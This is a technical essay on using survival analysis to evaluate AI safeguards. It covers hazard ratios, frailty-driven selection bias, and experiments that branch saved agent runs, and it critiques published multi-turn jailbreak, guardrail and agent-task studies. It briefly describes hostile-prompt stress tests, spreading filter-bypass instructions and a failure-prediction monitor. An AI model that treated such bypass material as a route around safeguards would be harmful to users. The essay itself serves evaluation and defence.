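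The two papers differ in what they assume about frailty. In the kidney and aspirin simulations, half the participants were frail and had ten times the hazard of the others throughout. Frailty of that kind can't by itself make a ratio fall from 2.84 to 0.32. Musta and Mooij place no limits on how each type's hazard may vary, so differences between types can explain almost any change in the ratio. An analyst willing to assume a limit on how much deployments differ can therefore learn something about fading from ordinary data. The aspirin figures suggest that a small study may not reveal much, since the test usually missed a real change.

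### A ratio for deployments that would survive either way

Researchers have looked for a better measure of the effect at a given time. The causal hazard ratio of Martinussen and colleagues is limited to individuals who would still be event-free at time t under either treatment. If T₁ and T₀ are a deployment's times to harm under the new and the old safeguard, it is

HR_C(t) = (rate of harm at t under the new safeguard, given T₀ ≥ t and T₁ ≥ t) / (rate under the old safeguard, given the same).

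Both rates refer to the same deployments, so the comparison is fair, but nobody can observe which deployments belong to this group.

The causal hazard ratio can also be a poor guide to a decision. Edelmann changes the previous section's example of three equal groups so that, after 0.69 months, group 1 has a hazard of 5 a month under the new safeguard instead of 1. Only group 1 would last that long under both safeguards, so the causal hazard ratio is 5, which indicates a large harm. Yet 28% of all deployments are harm-free at one month under the new safeguard, compared with 19% under the old, so the new one is still the better choice at the start. If group 1 is removed, no deployment would last that long under both safeguards, and the ratio does not exist.

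The causal hazard ratio does not reliably detect fading either. Musta and Mooij calculate that it rises from 0.25 to 0.50 in their situation where the effect grows for every deployment, and falls from 0.25 to 0.17 in the one where the effect fades for every deployment. One reason is that the mixture of deployments that would survive both with and without the safeguard differs between periods. The causal ratio of Post and colleagues keeps the mixture fixed by averaging hazards over the whole starting population, but it misleads in the same direction (0.49 where the effect grows and 0.23 where it fades). Because it is a ratio of averages, it gives most weight to whichever type of deployment has the higher hazard at the time.

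If the safeguard multiplies every deployment's hazard by the same factor, both causal ratios equal that factor. The ordinary hazard ratio can differ from it because it averages over two different groups of survivors. In the two-type population, for example, the factor is 0.50 but the ordinary ratio is 0.70 at month five. Musta and Mooij write that the ordinary ratio would also equal the factor, but their own formula for it averages over those two different groups.

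### Testing how much frailty would be needed

Axelrod and Nevo (2022), in *A sensitivity analysis approach for the causal hazard ratio*, accept that the data cannot determine the causal ratio and instead calculate it for a range of assumptions about frailty. They assume that frailty multiplies the hazard, stays fixed over time, and accounts for any link between an individual's two possible event times. With gamma frailty of variance θ, the result can be written as

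HR_C(t) = HR(t) × (S₀(t)/S₁(t))^θ,

where HR(t) is the observed ratio and S₀(t) and S₁(t) are harm-free survival under the old and new safeguards. To choose plausible values of θ, Axelrod and Nevo suggest thinking about how closely the two event times agree. Under this model their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) is θ/(θ + 2), so a θ of 1 means a correlation of one third.

In the two-type population at month five, the observed hazard ratio is 0.70, and survival is 34.4% without the safeguard and 53.3% with it. The formula gives 0.70 if the frailty variance θ is 0, about 0.57 if it is 0.5, and 0.45 if it is 1. Since the ratio began at 0.50, the same data could mean that the safeguard has faded or that it has grown slightly stronger. Even with the correct variance of 0.44, the formula gives 0.58 instead of the true 0.50, because it assumes that frailty follows a gamma distribution and frailty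 here has only two values. Axelrod and Nevo found only mild differences between the frailty distributions they tried in their two examples.

An analyst can also turn the formula round and ask how much frailty would explain a drift without any fading:

θ = log(HR(t)/HR(0)) / log(S₁(t)/S₀(t)).

Suppose the ratio has risen from 0.50 to 0.70, with 98% of deployments still harm-free under the old safeguard and 99% under the new. For differences in frailty alone to explain the rise, θ would have to be about 33, which means that the frailest 5% of deployments accounted for roughly 90% of the total hazard at the start. That seems unlikely if the harm is an agent's mistake on a routine task, so the operator should suspect that the safeguard is fading. It may well be true if the harm is deliberate misuse, in which case the rise is only weak evidence of fading.

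This calculation needs fairly precise estimates of the ratio at both times. Axelrod and Nevo describe a bladder cancer trial that compared an immunotherapy with chemotherapy in 625 patients. The hazard ratios for successive four-month periods were 1.34, 1.09 and 0.71. Even with this many patients, the intervals around the first two ratios ran from below one to well above it. When few harms occur in tests of AI systems, the intervals will often be even wider.

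When the evidence is ambiguous about whether a safeguard is fading, an operator who forecasts harm for a second year could calculate it once with a constant effect and once with a fading one. Similarly, England's health technology body, NICE, requires companies to include scenarios with a waning effect when they estimate a treatment's long-term value. Musta and Mooij would go further and report a range that reflects how little can be learned from the data about waning.

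### Switching safeguards partway through

An experiment can provide evidence about whether a safeguard is fading that ordinary follow-up cannot. Edelmann suggests that, under certain assumptions, researchers might estimate the hazard ratio that would result if everyone still at risk at time t were randomised again. He would treat this estimate as exploratory until something like a trial that changes treatment at that time confirmed it.

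In the two-type population, the operator could take the 267 deployments that are harm-free at month five under the new safeguard and randomly return half of them to the old one. Both halves would contain the same share of frail deployments, 27%, apart from chance. The hazard would be 0.104 a month in the half that kept the new safeguard and 0.208 in the half that went back, a ratio of 0.50. If the safeguard had weakened and now cut every hazard by only 30%, the ratio would be 0.70. Selection would begin again after the switch, so the comparison should cover a short period.

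However, the test would have to be larger. These 267 deployments would cause only about 36 harms in the month after the switch. To distinguish a ratio of 0.50 from one of 0.70 with 80% power, the operator would need roughly 280 harms, and so nearly eight times as many deployments.

AI testers may be able to do better by saving an agent run partway through and continuing copies of it under each safeguard. This is an extrapolation from Edelmann's suggestion, not an established method. It might work as follows:

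1. Run a set of tasks under the new safeguard up to step t, and save the complete state of every run that is still harm-free. This includes the conversation, the agent's notes, its files and the condition of the test environment.
2. From each saved state, start many continuations under the new safeguard and equally many under the old one.
3. Follow every continuation for the same small number of steps, and compare the rates of harm.
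4. Repeat this for several values of t.

Each comparison starts from identical copies, so even unmeasured frailty is exactly the same on both sides, whereas random assignment balances it only on average.

Repeated continuations matter because randomising the survivors again does not fully settle the question that Musta and Mooij raise. In their two situations, switching some survivors of the first period back to the old safeguard would give a ratio of about 0.49 where the effect is growing for both types and about 0.23 where it is fading for both. The operator could then tell the situations apart, but anyone who compared these ratios with the initial 0.25 would conclude that the growing effect was fading and the fading effect was growing. Both ratios are still the right ones for deciding whether to keep the safeguard, because they measure its effect on the deployments still running.

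To tell whether the safeguard has weakened for a given kind of deployment, the tester would have to compare the same task at different steps. With enough continuations, she could estimate a ratio for each task at step 5 and at step 20, then average the changes using fixed task weights. Rare harms would require many continuations. If 1% of continuations cause harm under the old safeguard, 1,000 of them would produce only about ten harms, too few for a useful ratio on a single task. Continuations from one saved state also resemble one another, so the analysis must not count them as independent deployments.

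Some runs can't be copied faithfully. As with repeated runs, a tester can't reproduce a live user, and a simulated one may give up sooner or try different tricks. She also can't restore an outside website or recall an email, so the method suits closed test environments. The saved history may also affect what happens next. If the new safeguard blocked an agent's earlier requests, that agent may behave differently under the old safeguard than one that was never blocked. If the safeguard is a change to the model itself, the old model would have to continue a history that another model wrote.

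Vaccine researchers have proposed a related experiment that avoids selection before time t. As Musta and Mooij describe it, Janvin and Stensrud's "challenge effect" compares vaccinated and unvaccinated people who have been isolated from an infection until time t and then exposed to it in the same way. Such trials are often unethical or impractical with people. An AI tester could give agents only harmless work for the first 50 steps and then present the same dangerous request under each safeguard. If the early work really was harmless, no frail deployments would have failed by then. The test would miss any fading caused by repeated attacks, since the agents would not have faced any.

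None of these experiments on single runs would detect fading caused by changes outside the runs, such as instructions for bypassing a filter spreading among users over several months. To detect it, the operator could start a new randomised batch of deployments every month and compare the hazard ratios from each batch's first few days. The groups in each batch would be comparable at the start, and selection would have little time to change them. If the early ratio rose from 0.50 in January to 0.70 in June, and the users and tasks had not otherwise changed, the safeguard would have become less effective.

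## What time-to-failure data on AI systems show

Hazard ratios mislead most when failures are common, when deployments differ widely in frailty, and when hazards change over time. Published tests of AI systems often meet at least two of these conditions, though most measure wrong answers or failed tasks rather than harm.

Li and colleagues provide one of the most detailed examples. Their test of nine language models used 700 questions from 39 academic subjects and up to eight hostile prompts per conversation, for a total of 36,951 turns. In the test set, 88 of 140 conversations (63%) failed. With failures this common, a hazard ratio can be far from the risk ratio, and selection has plenty of room to act. (The number 140 is puzzling. It is a fifth of the 700 questions, but the nine models must have produced over 4,000 conversations between them, and a fifth of those would be more than 800.)

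A wrong answer to an exam question is only a proxy for harm, and eight turns can pass in a few minutes. The study therefore provides little evidence about how quickly deployments cause harm over months, but it shows how the statistical problems arise in AI data.

The main covariates in Li and colleagues' analysis measure how prompts change in meaning. Prompt-to-prompt drift is the distance in meaning between each prompt and the one before, and cumulative drift is the sum of these distances over a conversation. Tests for proportional hazards rejected a constant ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift (p = 0.032 in the simpler Cox model and 0.021 in the more detailed one), but not for cumulative drift (p = 0.156 and 0.089). The strongest violation (p = 0.003) was in the terms that let the effect of drift differ between AI models. Li and colleagues report no separate test for the difference between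 the AI models themselves, so it is unclear whether a single hazard ratio could fairly compare any two of the nine.

### Poor forecasts from the Cox models

Li and colleagues also fitted accelerated failure time models, in which a covariate stretches or shrinks the time to failure instead of multiplying the hazard. They compared the models' forecasts using the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, and predicting 50% for every conversation scores 0.25. The score averaged about 0.34 for the Cox models and 0.18 for the accelerated failure time models over the eight turns. They attribute the difference partly to the failure of the proportional hazards assumption.

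That explanation cannot be right for their best model, which uses a Weibull distribution. If μ is the part of the model that depends on the covariates and k is the shape of the distribution, the hazard is

h(t) = k × t^(k − 1) × exp(−kμ).

For two conversations with different values of μ, the ratio of their hazards is exp(−k(μ₁ − μ₀)), which does not depend on t. The Weibull model therefore assumes proportional hazards too.

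The Cox scores are also suspiciously bad. From the third turn onwards they are worse than 0.25, the score for forecasting 50% for everyone. Non-proportional hazards alone would rarely cause this, because a Cox model's baseline hazard can take any shape and so can follow the overall failure rate. The cause may be how the researchers turned the fitted models into forecasts.

About three quarters of the gap between the Cox and Weibull scores comes from the last three turns, where some of the other scores look too good. One accelerated failure time model scores 0.000 at turn eight, which means its forecasts were almost perfect, although 52 of the 140 test conversations never failed. This could happen if the calculation left out the conversations censored at turn eight or counted them as failures, because predicting failure for every conversation would then always be correct. It could also happen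 if the covariates revealed how long each conversation had lasted.

### Does accumulated drift protect a conversation?

Surprisingly, sudden drift made failure more likely in the study, while accumulated drift seemed to protect against it. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio for prompt-to-prompt drift was about 4.7. Cumulative drift had a hazard ratio below one, and in the accelerated failure time models it lengthened the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the language model. Li and colleagues conclude that language models adapt as a conversation continues, and they treat the agreement between the hazard ratios and the accelerated failure time models as evidence that the effect is real.

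Selection could produce the same result in the Cox models. Suppose half of all conversations are frail, with a 20% chance of failing after a small change of subject and a 60% chance after a large one. The other half are robust, with chances of 2% and 6%. At one turn, a random half of each type gets a large change and the rest get a small one. At the next turn, every remaining conversation gets a small change, and past drift has no effect on the chance of failure.

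Frail conversations make up 30% of the survivors after the large change and 45% after the small one. At the next turn, 7.4% of the first group and 10.1% of the second fail, a ratio of 0.73. The large change has already removed more of the frail conversations, and this alone makes higher cumulative drift appear to cut the risk by about a quarter.

The accelerated failure time models may have a different problem, because they use one summary of drift per conversation and longer conversations may have had more time to accumulate drift. The Cox models avoid this by comparing conversations that have reached the same turn. Neither the article nor its appendices explain how the researchers computed the summaries or which turns they covered.

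If the summaries covered the whole conversation, survivors would have higher totals simply because they lasted longer. With a drift of 0.5 between prompts, a conversation that fails at turn three accumulates 1.0, while one that survives all eight turns accumulates 3.5. The length of a conversation would even follow exactly from two of its summaries:

number of turns = 1 + cumulative drift / average drift between prompts.

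In a model that includes both total and average drift, a higher total would be associated with a longer conversation and a higher average with a shorter one. These are the two effects the study reports, and they would appear even if drift had no influence on failure. Agreement between the two kinds of model therefore does not rule out selection, because different biases could produce the same result in both.

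Elsewhere in the article, cumulative drift appears harmful rather than protective. Conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift, which the article classes as high-risk, had a median survival of 4.2 turns, compared with more than 7.8 for low-risk ones. The follow-up prompts also came from eight fixed templates, and none of the covariates recorded which template came next, so particular prompts may account for some of the apparent effect of drift.

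Testers could settle the question with a version of the vaccine researchers' challenge experiment. They could randomly vary how much the subject changes between several harmless prompts, then use the same hostile prompt at the same turn in every conversation.

Drift could still help predict failure even if it has no protective effect. Li and colleagues built a monitor that estimates the chance of failure within the next two turns. It gave a warning in 76% of the conversations that later failed and in 19% of those that did not. They tested it only on past conversations, and its accuracy would be in doubt if the summaries had revealed the outcome.

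### Hazards with different shapes

The marshmallow experiment by Bogdanov and colleagues gives clearer evidence that hazards differ in shape between AI systems. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard over the 20 steps, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to fail at the start. The hazards for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small peaked twice, the second time late in the task. Hazards with such different shapes cannot be proportional, so a single hazard ratio comparing them would depend on how many steps the test had. However, the researchers classified the stated reasons for 4,545 failures by Gemini and only 15 by GPT-4o-mini, which is too few to establish the shape of GPT-4o-mini's hazard.

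The same experiment shows how much frailty can depend on an agent's instructions. At any given step, the odds of taking the small reward were 8.65 times as high for agents told to play a child as for agents told to play an adult. Telling an agent that it craved marshmallows multiplied the odds by about 4.2, compared with stating no preference. If these effects multiply, as the regression assumes, together they produce a 36-fold difference in the odds. Abrahamowicz and colleagues regarded 15-fold differences between patients as extreme. An operator can adjust for instructions it wrote, but a developer may not know what instructions its customers have written.

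*TAF-MED* (2026) measured an event closer to real harm. It counts any unsafe medical guidance as a failure, across 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The first response was unsafe in 26% of conversations. Of the 2,915 with a safe first response, 54% failed at the second turn. Of the 1,350 that remained, 17% failed at the third.

By the third turn, few conversations with the weakest models were left to fail, so the fall from 54% to 17% does not mean that a conversation becomes safer with time. Among conversations that began safely, the share that later failed ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. First-turn rankings did not fully predict which models would stay safe, so a one-turn test could have favoured the wrong model.

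### Does an agent's hazard fall during a task?

There is a similar dispute about declining hazards in research on AI agents. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, gives agents software tasks and records how long each takes a skilled person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, treated that human time as the length of the task and success as survival to the end. He found a constant hazard per minute of human time fitted METR's results reasonably well.

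If the hazard is constant, the longest tasks that an agent completes 80% of the time should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times as long as the longest it completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that the 80% length is generally between a sixth and a quarter of the 50% length.

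A Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k), can fit such ratios. Here s sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls during a task (k below 1), stays constant (k equal to 1) or rises (k above 1). The predicted ratio is 0.32^(1/k), so a ratio between one quarter and one sixth corresponds to a k between 0.82 and 0.63. Hamilton (2026) fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, while for humans it was about 0.37. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard.

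But the decline could come from differences between tasks. METR's data contain each task at only one length, so the curve mixes easy and hard tasks, and the hard ones tend to fail however short they are. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao makes it exact for the curve that METR fits,

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the task length with 50% success and β sets how steeply success declines. If β is at most 1, a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard can produce this curve. More generally, a Weibull hazard within tasks can produce it with any k of at least β, including values above 1. If k equals β, the required frailty follows a gamma distribution with a variance of 1, the value used in several earlier examples. A larger k requires frailty so widely spread that its mean is infinite.

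Repeated runs of the same task can separate these explanations. If a task's frailty is Z, one run succeeds with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k). Two independent runs both succeed with the square of this probability:

exp(−2Z(t/s)^k) = exp(−Z(2^(1/k) × t/s)^k).

If time to failure follows a Weibull distribution with shape parameter k, the chance that two independent runs both succeed on a task equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. Suppose an agent completes 60-minute tasks half the time. If the hazard within a task is constant (k = 1), two runs will both succeed half the time on 30-minute tasks. That length is 42 minutes if k is 2 and 19 minutes if k is 0.6.

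When Zhao applied this method to METR's data, no model's 95% interval indicated a declining hazard within tasks. In the older of METR's two data releases, every interval based on runs from separate batches indicated a rising hazard for five leading models. The newer release gave weaker evidence of a rising hazard. Three of the five leading models with suitable data had intervals that indicated one, but none of ten models did when Zhao kept only the tasks whose length was measured by timing people.

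These findings rest on assumptions that METR's data cannot confirm, such as that difficulty varies as much among short tasks as among long ones. Runs that fail together because of a shared technical fault would make a hazard appear to rise, so Zhao compared runs from separate batches. Random errors in the human times would have the opposite effect. A k above 1 could also mean that tasks get harder for AI faster than they get longer for people. Zhao concludes that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could distinguish these explanations.

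There is stronger evidence that tasks differ in frailty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same result in 83% of cases. The figure would be about 60% if runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person. Two tasks that take a person equally long can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for an AI agent. Human time was an especially poor guide for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, a range over which the average difficulty for AI hardly changed.

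If METR's curve has the same β for all agents, the hazard ratio between two agents cannot be constant unless they are equally good. Nguyen and Fithian found that sharing β usually improved forecasts, although their own more flexible models did better still. If β is 0.8 and agent B's 50% length is four times agent A's, the hazard ratio of B to A is 0.33 on very short tasks, 0.50 at A's 50% length and 0.66 at B's. If the agents instead have Weibull curves with the same k, the ratio is constant. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's for seven others, so the overall success curves do not show whether agents' hazards are proportional.

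A controlled experiment gives more direct evidence of a rising hazard. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total and gave them all the information and instructions they needed at each turn. Accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, even when they replaced the history with an error-free one. The task was the same throughout, so differences between tasks cannot explain the drop.

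Accuracy fell further when the researchers put errors into the history, except in models that reason at length before they answer. This effect begins only after a first error, so it cannot change the time to first failure. But if one harm similarly makes the next more likely, neither a hazard ratio nor mean harm-free time reflects the later harms.

### Safeguards compared over several turns

Few comparisons of AI safeguards report survival curves. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) does, for safety-trained models and their base versions over ten turns. Failure is the first response that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. The safety-trained models had higher Kaplan–Meier curves in every part of the test and at both model sizes, while the base models' curves often fell below 50%. The result did not depend on the exact threshold.

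Other studies report the share of harmful responses at each turn. *SaplingGuard* (2026) tests a guardrail for adolescents' conversations with nine language models.

| Turn | Harmful responses, no guardrail | Harmful responses, guardrail | Ratio | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.65% | 6.24% | 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 19.84% | 4.41% | 0.22 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 23.23% | 5.17% | 0.22 | 18.1 |

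Over the whole test, the guardrail reduced the share of harmful responses from 17.10% to 5.27%, a ratio of 0.31, which does not match the ratio at any of the three turns. Conversations apparently stayed in the count after a harmful response, so these shares are not hazards, and the ratio cannot have changed because conversations prone to harmful responses dropped out. The guardrail's effect therefore probably did differ between turns. The figures do not show how many conversations had at least one harmful response.

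A single overall percentage doesn't show when harm occurred. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) reports that its safeguard reduced harmful completions from 86.36% to 9.85% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 14.39% to 0.76% for GPT-5 mini. The absolute reductions are 76.5 and 13.6 percentage points, and the risk ratios are 0.11 and 0.05. But the ratio of cumulative hazards, log S₁ / log S₀, is 0.05 for both models, where S₁ and S₀ are the proportions without harmful completions with and without the safeguard. This is only weak evidence that hazard ratios carry over between systems better than risk ratios do. The percentages match counts out of 132, which would make the 0.76% a single conversation, so the agreement could easily be due to chance.

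All of these studies use artificial conversations or tasks. A limited search found no study that follows real deployments until they cause delayed harm. *Agent Delivery Engineering Predictive Reliability Framework* (2026) proposes a Cox model for agents in operation, but calls its survival curves a hypothesis. Bogdanov and colleagues warn that their experiment does not represent deployment. It is therefore unknown how widely real deployments differ in frailty or how their hazards change over months.

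### Reporting one comparison

The following invented example shows how an operator that followed real deployments could report the results. The operator randomly assigns 1,000 deployments to an old safeguard and 1,000 to a new one. Before the test, it sets the horizon at six months, when it plans to replace both safeguards. At the end of each of the first five months, 20 harm-free deployments in each group leave the test because customers' contracts expire.

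The main figure would show both harm-free survival curves, with the numbers at risk printed underneath. The table gives the same information.

| Month | At risk, old | At risk, new | Harm-free, old | Harm-free, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 940 | 962 | 96.0% | 98.2% |
| 2 | 886 | 925 | 92.5% | 96.5% |
| 3 | 838 | 889 | 89.6% | 94.8% |
| 4 | 794 | 853 | 87.0% | 93.1% |
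| 5 | 754 | 818 | 84.8% | 91.5% |
| 6 | 736 | 803 | 82.8% | 89.8% |

The written result could be as follows:

> We observed 164 first harms under the old safeguard and 97 under the new one. Cumulative incidence at six months was 17.2% and 10.2%, a difference of 7.0 percentage points (95% interval 3.9 to 10.0). Over the same 183 days, mean harm-free time was 165 days under the old safeguard and 173 under the new one, a gain of 8 days (5 to 12). These estimates describe what would have happened if no contracts had ended early, and they assume the deployments that left had the same risk as those that stayed. The supplementary Cox hazard ratio over six months, unadjusted for covariates, was 0.57 (0.44 to 0.73).

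Operators should define the harm in their report and explain how they detected it, since a safeguard that made harms harder to notice would look better than it was. If they adjust for task type, they should list the covariates and report standardised curves, so that readers can compare the result with an unadjusted test.

If the operator added hazard ratios for separate periods, it would need to add another warning. In this example, the ratio rises from 0.49 in the first three months to 0.69 in the last three, but the difference could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.18). The rise also comes from the old group, whose hazard falls from 4.0% in the first month to 2.4% in the sixth, while the new group's stays at about 1.8%. Selection could explain the old group's falling hazard, so the operator should not report that the new safeguard is becoming less effective.
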